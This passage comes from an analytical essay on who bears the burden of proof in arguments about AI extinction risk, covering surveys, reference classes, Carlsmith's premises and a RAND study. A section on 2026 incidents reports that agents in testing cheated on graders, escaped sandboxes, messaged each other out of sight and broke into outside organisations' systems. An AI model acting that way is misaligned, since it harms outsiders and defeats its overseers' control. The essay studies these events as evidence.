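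*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people check who forecasts accurately. This works for milestones in AI progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but not for extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods of a long-running survey of AI researchers gives a better reply, which is that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that declines to regulate because the probability is unknown is acting as if the probability were too low to justify regulation.

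### Whether safety is the extraordinary claim

Some proponents apply the maxim to predictions of safety instead. An online post, *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, starts from five premises: AI keeps improving, more intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to give AI human values, resources are finite, and people could not stop an AI more intelligent than themselves. It concludes that danger is the ordinary expectation, which makes safety the extreme claim.

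Commenters on the post were unconvinced, including some who worry about AI. One pointed out that everyone thinks their own beliefs follow naturally from the evidence, so by this standard no claim would look extraordinary to the person making it. Another observed that a commercially useful AI has to do roughly what its users want, which gives companies a reason to work on control as they improve the product. All five premises also need to be true. If they are independent, the chance of that is about 33% when each has an 80% chance of being true, and 0.03% when each has a 20% chance.

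A simpler version of the argument relies on the observation that less capable beings rarely control more capable ones. Geoffrey Hinton has said that the only example he knows is a baby controlling its mother. A company that promises to build superintelligence and keep it under control is therefore predicting something with almost no precedent, and by Sagan's maxim the company should have extraordinary evidence.

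This is a good argument against anyone who asserts that developers will keep control. It is weaker against someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction, since superintelligence may never be built, or people may lose control of it and survive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is built, a 90% chance that people then permanently lose control, and a 10% chance that this loss leads to extinction. The probability of losing control is 45%, but the probability of extinction is 4.5%. Many proponents would call either outcome a catastrophe, but the argument supports their prediction of lost control far better than it supports a prediction of extinction.

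### Choosing the past cases

Both sides argue from experience, but they compare AI with different things. The past cases someone uses to estimate a probability are called a *reference class*. Hume's prince used water in India as his reference class, but he should have used water in cold countries.

A skeptic would naturally choose new technologies in general as the reference class. People have introduced thousands of them and none has caused human extinction, which suggests a tiny probability that the next one will. However, almost none of them could make plans or act without an operator, the abilities that worry proponents. AI's own record is no better as a guide. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend, and that any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction.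 But such a trend would describe current systems, while the worry is about future ones.

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are a better match for the fear that people will misuse AI. They show that a technology can put hundreds of millions of lives at risk and that decades can pass without the worst happening. We can learn little from them about machines that act against everyone's wishes.

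People who predict catastrophe often compare humanity's relation to advanced AI with other species' relation to humans. Humans have driven many species to extinction, usually without meaning to, and chimpanzees now depend on human goodwill. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss animal extinctions as a guide because they provide no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligence or lose control of it. That is true, but the comparison is relevant to what might happen if people did lose control. Another weakness is that companies train AI to be useful to people, whereas nobody designed humans to be useful to chimpanzees.

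A skeptic could answer that people do sometimes control others who are more capable than they are. Shareholders employ managers who understand the business better, and politicians employ nuclear physicists. These arrangements usually last, but they depend on employees who need wages, fear prison and can't outthink everyone else combined. They are therefore a reasonable guide to AI at about the human level but a poor one beyond it.

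None of these classes fits the whole prediction. They work better for separate parts of it: whether superintelligence will arrive, whether people will lose control, and whether they will then die. A forecaster who can't choose between classes should average them, as the court in Talbot Page's example averaged its candidate probabilities. Averaging makes a very low prior hard to maintain. Suppose a skeptic thinks that AI resembles other new technologies, which gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, and that the comparison with other species would give 30%. To keep the overall prior at 0.1%, the skeptic can give the comparison with other species a weight of only about 0.3%, which is a very confident opinion on a question that nobody knows how to settle. The 30% is also a guess, and proponents can't raise the prior just by naming a frightening comparison.

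### What AI researchers think

Expert opinion might show that the prior is not so low, or might count as evidence for the prediction itself. In the 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. Alexander adds that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The risk question combined two outcomes, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so we can't tell from the answers how many researchers expect people to die and how many expect them to live on without power.

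*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous round in more detail. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. They offered payment, did not mention risk in the invitation, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of the extinction question, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the version with no time limit or other condition had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad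 outcome.

If worried people were more likely to reply, the effect was probably too small to matter. AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. By contrast, the audience that chose to attend the public event, a discussion of AI risk at Harvard, had a median of around 50% before it began.

AI experts who have barely thought about catastrophic risk are not experts on it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas are the least worried. People who predict catastrophe may infer that these experts are less worried because they know less, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to study the ideas.

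Small changes in the wording of survey questions greatly affect the answers. Taken together, the 2023 respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking for a probability of extinction encourages alarming answers. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), produced an estimate of about one in three for "bad" or "extremely bad" outcomes, a much broader category than extinction.

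In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers which one thing worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), and 87% of the 4,260 people in the sample thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues treat these results as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, but the results don't contradict the Grace survey. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Also, only about 4% of the people invited gave usable responses.

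How much the Grace survey should change anyone's estimate of the danger depends on how likely researchers would be to give such answers if AI were harmless. If excitement about their own field would have produced similar figures anyway, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The answers also aren't independent, because researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so 1,580 answers amount to far fewer than 1,580 pieces of evidence. If they were independent, and each were just 1% likelier in a world where the danger was real, together they would multiply the odds of danger by more than six million.

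AI Impacts describes its results as rough estimates that refute the assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried. This modest claim seems right. The survey is a good reason to reject the comparison with alien visitors and a reason to doubt a prior of 1 in 1,000, but it does not show that 10% is correct.

Researchers may have become more worried since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Neither report gives a probability to compare with the earlier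 ones.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The cautious forecasts of AI capabilities have done badly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on another panel that year gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. People using AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

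AI researchers have also revised their forecasts quickly. Between two AI Impacts surveys fourteen months apart, the year by which they saw an even chance of automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

Skeptics can therefore no longer defend a low prior by saying that AI will remain far below human experts at difficult reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, if one must trust either, also looks weaker now. Events have not clearly refuted other doubts about capabilities. For example, O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

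These surprises affect only one part of the estimate, the chance that superintelligence arrives. Suppose someone used to put that chance at 10%, and the chance of catastrophe if it did arrive at 0.1%, which made the overall chance of catastrophe 0.01%. If they now put the chance of arrival at 90%, the overall chance is still only 0.09%. Being so wrong about arrival might reasonably make them less confident in the 0.1% figure, but the mathematical results don't provide a replacement. Gary Marcus already grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive, so he can accept all of these results without changing his position.

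## Skeptics' demand for a concrete mechanism

Marcus's remaining objection is that people who predict extinction have not explained how AI would cause it. Many skeptics make some version of this complaint, but they are not all asking for the same thing.

Some skeptics want a *possible path*, a sequence of events that could really happen and would end in catastrophe. Marcus asks Jacob Coxon for one, as did reporters who covered Coxon's warning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the two usual routes, misuse and loss of control, but Marcus would want to know what happens next.

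Others want a path that is probable as well as imaginable. Melanie Mitchell calls the prediction very unlikely, so describing another scenario would not change her mind unless it came with a reason to expect that scenario.

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked for a *formal model*, a set of equations that other people can inspect and test against data.

Finally, some skeptics want an *observed instance*. In May 2024 Yann LeCun wrote on X that researchers need at least the hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before anyone urgently works out how to control AI much smarter than people. Nobody can observe extinction in advance, so a reasonable skeptic would have to accept an instance of part of the process, such as an AI that evades its developers' controls.

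Showing a possible path to harm roughly meets the legal burden of production. Showing that the path is probable helps meet the burden of persuasion, and how probable it must be depends on how harmful a mistake in either direction would be. Models and observed instances are kinds of evidence, so a skeptic who insists on one of them is setting a standard of proof and should justify that standard.

### Cowen's call for a model

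In an interview linked from *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argued that people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes the main passage. Cowen had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had modelled how the world is supposed to end. He said there are many models of COVID and climate change that people can evaluate and check against data, but he could not find one for AI risk after about 20 years of serious discussion. A column on Advisor Perspectives (2023) similarly complains that the pessimists lack the large body of peer-reviewed research that supports warnings about climate change.

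Cowen is right that a model has advantages over an essay. The modeler has to state every assumption, and a critic can change one and see how the result changes. But epidemic models are useful mainly because their inputs can be measured. Early in an outbreak, doctors can count how many people each patient infects. A model of AI catastrophe would need a figure for how often highly capable systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Nobody has measured that, so the modeler would have to guess, and putting the guess into an equation would not make it more accurate.

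Researchers have modelled parts of the problem. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in a large class of simple decision problems, keeping options open is the best way to pursue most possible goals, and this often includes not being switched off. But the theorem is about ideal planners, and the systems that companies train are not ideal. In 2023 the economist Charles Jones modelled how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. His model takes the risk as an input, and neither it nor Turner's theorem yields a probability of catastrophe.

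Proponents could reply that governments prepare for wars by asking experts on the countries involved, without an equation that predicts wars. That is a fair objection to requiring a formal model, although experts on war can study hundreds of earlier wars.

### Foreseeing a defeat without foreseeing the moves

Some proponents think that even asking for a path is a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs defeat the best human players. Someone who sits down against such a program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. (Anyone who could predict all the program's moves would play as well as it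 does.)

Yudkowsky had explained the reasoning years earlier in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He cannot guess which moves Garry Kasparov will play against a lesser grandmaster, but he can predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows Kasparov's goal and believes Kasparov is good enough to achieve it. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict where they will end up without being able to predict each turn.

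The chess analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks a proponent must describe the moves before predicting the defeat. But the prediction in chess has a lot of support, and the prediction about AI lacks most of it.

Chess players have ratings, which come from the results of thousands of games. If one player's rating is d points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

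1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Magnus Carlsen's chess rating has been about 2,850, and the program Stockfish's is about 3,550 by one estimate. A 700-point difference means Carlsen should score less than 2% of the available points against Stockfish. This figure is crude because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other, but it is safe to conclude that Stockfish is far stronger. There is no equivalent rating for AI against humanity because no such contests have taken place.

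A chess program's goal is also known, because its programmers built it to win against an opponent who wants it to lose. The AI risk debate is partly about whether a superintelligence would be humanity's opponent at all. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would be, partly because it would gather resources and resist correction. Their prediction depends on those arguments, and the chess comparison doesn't strengthen them.

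Chess players also start with equal forces, but in a conflict with AI, humanity would start with the power stations, factories and armies. A grandmaster with an extra queen should beat the strongest program in a slow game, so superior skill does not overcome every disadvantage. Humanity's advantage may shrink, since companies and governments are giving AI systems increasing access to things that matter.

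People know all the rules of chess but not all the laws of nature. This difference could support either side. However clever it was, an AI might need years of experiments before it could build a new weapon. But it might also discover possibilities that people would not recognise even if they saw the plans. Yudkowsky has compared this to sending the design of an air conditioner to the eleventh century. People who built it would still be surprised by the cold air, because they would not know the physics.

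The record of chess answers the common objection that eight billion people could pool their efforts. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says its author would bet his life savings that the chess program AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single game. Even a human world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet in 1999.

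The other objection is that AI still makes silly mistakes. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish wrongly evaluates as winning. Stockfish still beats every human because such positions rarely decide a game.

Wars are probably a better comparison than chess, because they involve real resources and no fixed rules. Bengio points to the European invasions of the Americas, where superior technology was catastrophic for the weaker side. But Afghan insurgents outlasted both the Soviet Union and the United States. Proponents can correctly reply that neither superpower was trying to kill everyone in Afghanistan, which again shows how much depends on what the stronger side wants. This mixed record justifies worry about a conflict with a superintelligence, but not the confidence that we would lose, which a human chess player can have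 against Stockfish.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, argues that the step from superhuman intelligence to the power to kill everyone is the weakest in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It argues that they overestimate how much the technology will transform the world and underestimate how easily people will keep control. The chess comparison cannot settle that disagreement because it assumes that intelligence also wins outside games, which the article questions.

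### Carlsmith's six premises

Other proponents have tried to give skeptics what they ask for. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), divides the path to catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the premises before it are true:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks such as scientific research (65%).
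2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in such ways and do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars (65%).
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
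6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Unlike the version of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, this one does not require AI to improve itself explosively. It also lets people identify which premises they disagree about. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80% doubles the overall probability, while lowering the fifth from 40% to 4% cuts it to a tenth.

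The argument is less helpful for settling those disagreements. Carlsmith published risk estimates from several reviewers of his report. David Thorstad put the overall risk below 0.01%, and Soares put it above 75%. The argument gives reasons for each step, but careful readers' estimates differ by a factor of several thousand, so it has not shown that the path is probable.

Skeptics who want a mechanism will look mainly at Carlsmith's fifth premise. He discusses ways AI systems might gain power, such as hacking and persuasion, but he does not calculate his 40% estimate from them. The estimate is his judgement of how likely some method would be to work.

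### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, looked for specific ways AI could cause human extinction and published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The hypothesis rested on people being too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and a single such scenario would refute it.

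The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician worked out how an AI might try to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They asked only whether it could succeed, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads in the world, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the usable farmland. Most people might die, but some would survive and could rebuild.

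Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to restore the species. Vermeer says that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. In its report, quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team says it could not determine whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk and cannot rule it out.

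The surprising result concerned the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, and a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that AI's contribution is unclear.

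In every scenario, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer thinks someone could build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

So a team that expected to find no possible path found one, or something close to it. This should count as stronger evidence than a similar finding by people who were already worried. It provides little information about probability, since RAND did not estimate how likely an AI would be to acquire the four capabilities. The finding on nuclear weapons is also reassuring only about extinction, since a war that killed seven billion people would still be a catastrophe.

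The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, replied that RAND had looked at the wrong stage. It argued that once an AI has taken control, it does not need a special weapon or need to hurry. People have committed genocide with simple tools, and an AI that nobody could remove would have as long as it liked to reach the survivors. This is a good answer to the point about isolated communities, but it assumes that people have already lost control for good, and skeptics who ask for a mechanism usually want to know how that would happen.

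Although Vermeer found a possible path to extinction, he still opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks its benefits are too valuable to give up for a highly uncertain danger.

### Losing control without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a path to human disempowerment that doesn't require any AI to aim at extinction, deceive anyone or disobey an order. It starts from the idea that large institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, each company has good reason to replace its staff, but institutions then have less reason to serve people's interests. The owners of automated companies could use their wealth to influence governments, which could pass laws that favour more automation.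 Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process.

Oil wealth offers some precedent for how governments might behave if income from AI made them less dependent on their citizens. Many political scientists think governments funded by oil are less accountable to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Norway, though, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A skeptic could say that rich democracies would likewise remain democratic if they drew their income from AI. But Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government hardly needs them.

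Kulveit and colleagues do better than most proponents at explaining how humans could lose control, because companies and governments already have reasons to take each step they describe. Their scenario ends in a permanent loss of human influence but not necessarily in extinction, so it doesn't answer Marcus, who wants to know how everyone would die.

### Too vague or too detailed

Proponents have trouble answering skeptics who ask how a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. If they say only that it would find a way, skeptics call the answer speculation. A detailed story is open to doubt at every step. Even if each step has a 90% chance of following from the last, a ten-step story has only about a 35% chance of coming true.

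Details also mislead the audience by making a story sound more likely when they make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave the higher probability, although the invasion and suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) discusses this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, as a hazard for people who think about disasters. *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* nevertheless includes an extinction story. Such stories are better read as attempts to show that a path exists than as forecasts.

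Separating the probability of a story from the probability of its ending resolves the bind, because an ending can be much more probable than any one story that leads to it. A mechanic can't say which part of a neglected old car will fail first, and each part will probably last the year, but she can still expect the car to break down within the year. Suppose there are 50 paths to an AI catastrophe, each with a 0.2% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%.

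The paths are not independent, though, because most of them require an AI that acts against people and can outwit them. Suppose the chance of such an AI is 10%, and that it would then have a 2% chance of succeeding by each of the 50 paths. Each path still has an overall chance of 0.2%, but the total falls to about 6.4%. Now suppose the chance of such an AI is only 1%, and that it would have a 20% chance of succeeding by each path. Each path again has an overall chance of 0.2%, but the total can't be more than 1%, however many paths anyone thinks of.

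Both sides therefore gain more by arguing about the condition that the scenarios share, that AI acts against people, than by arguing about individual scenarios. In the middle example, proving that one of the 50 paths is impossible reduces the total only from 6.4% to 6.3%, while showing that AI is half as likely to act against people halves it. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons is a refutation of the first kind. Proponents likewise gain little from adding a fifty-first scenario, especially if it is a variation on the fiftieth. Carlsmith tries to give evidence for the shared condition in his third and fourth premises.

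Dividing a prediction into steps can also make it look less likely than it is. People often give every step a cautious probability, such as 50%, and forget that a later step may be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. On any subject, six steps at 50% each give a combined probability of less than 2%.

### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems would act against their developers' wishes came from experiments designed to provoke such behaviour. That summer, several models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability.

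The largest incident began while OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased research model, in sandboxes (isolated computers meant to have no internet access). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents found flaws in a service inside the company's network and used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages. It also reports that in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR, a research institute that investigated independently, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

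The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

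OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four causes: training that had rewarded cheating, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

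Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. In July, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

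Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly said they were in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that account after a longer investigation, in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the outside world was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

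These are observed instances of AI systems evading their developers' restrictions and harming outsiders when nobody had told them to. LeCun blames bad engineering, and the companies' findings partly support him. Monitoring that OpenAI had not switched on would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. But bad engineering explains only how the models were able to get out, not why they tried or why some continued after recognising that they were probably not allowed to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so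 no misconfiguration had let it out.

The incidents do less to show a possible path to extinction. RAND thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and all of the models lacked two of them: the aim of killing everyone and the ability to survive without human maintainers. The models gained access to computers, but not to weapons or chemical plants. OpenAI's agents did go largely unnoticed for weeks, although staff had seen some of the activity in late May without understanding what it meant.

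The incidents support parts of the argument that the path is probable. The agents that gathered passwords for general use behaved much as proponents had predicted, since access helps with almost any goal. This makes Carlsmith's fourth premise more believable, although the damage was far below a trillion dollars. The incidents give much less support to his fifth premise, that such behaviour grows until people permanently lose power, because the companies eventually regained control. Mitchell's belief that a superintelligent system would care about human values now seems less plausible, but the agents that refused to join in are some evidence for it.

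Nobody has turned the incidents into a formal model, though they have produced figures that might go into one. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Claude Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the program that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The kind of model Cowen wants would need both the true rate of harmful actions under these conditions and the frequency of the conditions themselves. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the OpenAI incident, calls the science of these risks "nascent" at best, and wants outside investigators to publish as much of their raw evidence as they can so that other scientists can draw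 their own conclusions.

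## Arguments that developers must show their systems are safe

Many proponents would say that Cowen and Marcus are asking the wrong people for evidence, because the companies that build AI should have to show it is safe. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, "just like with any other product or service". He wants them to show that an AI will be safe regardless of how capable it is, what it learns or how long people use it.

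In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) turned this into a policy proposal for the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted that November. Both worked for the campaign group ControlAI. They proposed two limits on the computation used to train a model. A company that exceeded the lower limit would have to give regulators "affirmative evidence" that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Only a single international laboratory could exceed the higher limit, which they set at 10^24 arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI had used about 20 times as many to train GPT-4, which was already on sale. The proposal would therefore have banned private companies from developing the most capable models, whatever evidence they had.

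Miotti and Wasil were partly responding to *responsible scaling policies*, in which AI companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and act if they find any. They object that these policies reverse the usual burden of proof, because auditors have to show that a model is dangerous and the company can continue until they do. This objection is a little unfair to Anthropic, whose policy called for tests early enough to leave a margin of safety. But if a test missed a danger, the company could still proceed.

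A few weeks after the summit, Stuart Russell also told a US Senate forum that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). He had already complained to a festival audience that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Fortune, 2023).

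Neither Miotti nor Russell has softened his position since. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, repeated the proposals almost unchanged, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* now calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, as Tegmark's institute did in 2025. In a Guardian column of June 2026, according to AInauten's summary, Russell asked for licences and minimum safety standards before companies build frontier systems as well as before they release them. The earlier requirement matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, when a rule that applied only at release would not yet have taken effect.

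### Five reasons to put the burden on developers

Supporters of the rule usually give several reasons together, but each is easier to judge separately, first for ordinary products and then for AI.

The simplest argument is that developers create the risk, and anyone who creates a new danger should have to show that it is acceptable. We expect a bridge's engineer, not its drivers, to calculate whether it will carry the traffic. But we don't ask for calculations from someone who lays a plank across a ditch, or from most people who release a phone app, although they create risks too. We ask for them with bridges because everyone knows how a falling bridge kills people. So the argument applies to AI only if there is already some reason to think AI is more like the bridge than the plank. It is also stronger for systems that escape control than for misuse by someone such as a terrorist, who shares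 the responsibility.

Developers also impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reports Russell's complaint that AI executives are playing Russian roulette and that human civilisation could become "collateral damage". People may risk their own lives, but they need permission to risk anyone else's. A company that cannot ask everyone should at least have to show that the risk is tiny. The lack of consent hardly matters for a new food, because shoppers who distrust a new sweetener can choose not to buy it, but nobody can opt out of extinction.

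Individual consent is too strict a test, though. Every aeroplane puts people on the ground at slight risk, and if each of them had a veto, nobody would fly. Societies avoid this problem by letting governments decide on everyone's behalf. The argument from consent therefore shows that a public authority should decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, but not that the authority must demand proof of safety. Voters might knowingly accept the risk of a technology that could cure their diseases. Miotti and Wasil cite a poll in which 82% of Americans wanted to slow AI down. This is some evidence that the public has not consented, but not that AI is dangerous, since the public can misjudge risks. In one international survey, 47% of Spaniards called genetically modified food unsafe and only 13% safe, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe.

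Another reason to put the burden on AI companies is that, like taxpayers, they hold most of the relevant information. They can produce evidence about their models more easily than auditors, who have less money, fewer specialists and limited access to the newest systems. This supports a burden of production better than a burden of persuasion, because it explains why a company should hand over what it knows but not why it should lose if the evidence is inconclusive.

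The companies' advantage in knowledge is also smaller than it looks. A bridge engineer knows why the bridge stands up, and a programmer can read the code of an ordinary app. But according to Russell's statement, the inner workings of large language models "remain a mystery", even to those who train them. Cotra says that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders could verify or refute. Requiring such claims would be a sensible start.

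The argument from profit is partly that whoever collects the gains from a product should, in fairness, pay to test it. But the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the total benefit from their innovations. If developers pay the whole cost of proving safety, they will abandon some products whose total benefit would have justified the tests.

Profit also gives companies a motive to underrate danger. Yampolskiy points to the tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. But this motive is mainly a reason to have an independent judge. American food companies had the burden of proof, but for decades the law let them decide for themselves that a new ingredient was "generally recognized as safe", without telling the regulator.

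Many AI executives warn the public about their own products, which is unusual. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that this led people to ask what the companies had to gain. Alexander answers that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. Russell thinks the chief executives of the main companies would each like to stop racing but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, even honest executives will take risks they dislike, and a rule will work only if it binds all of them.

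The best reason to make developers show their systems are safe is that nobody could undo the worst outcomes. When mistakes can be corrected, people can release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world. The company withdrew the update in under two hours, and most of the computers were working again within about a week. Physical structures can sometimes be fixed this way too. London's Millennium Bridge swayed when crowds first crossed it in 2000, so engineers closed it, fitted dampers and reopened it. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to fix the mistake, so developers would need evidence that the system was safe before releasing it.

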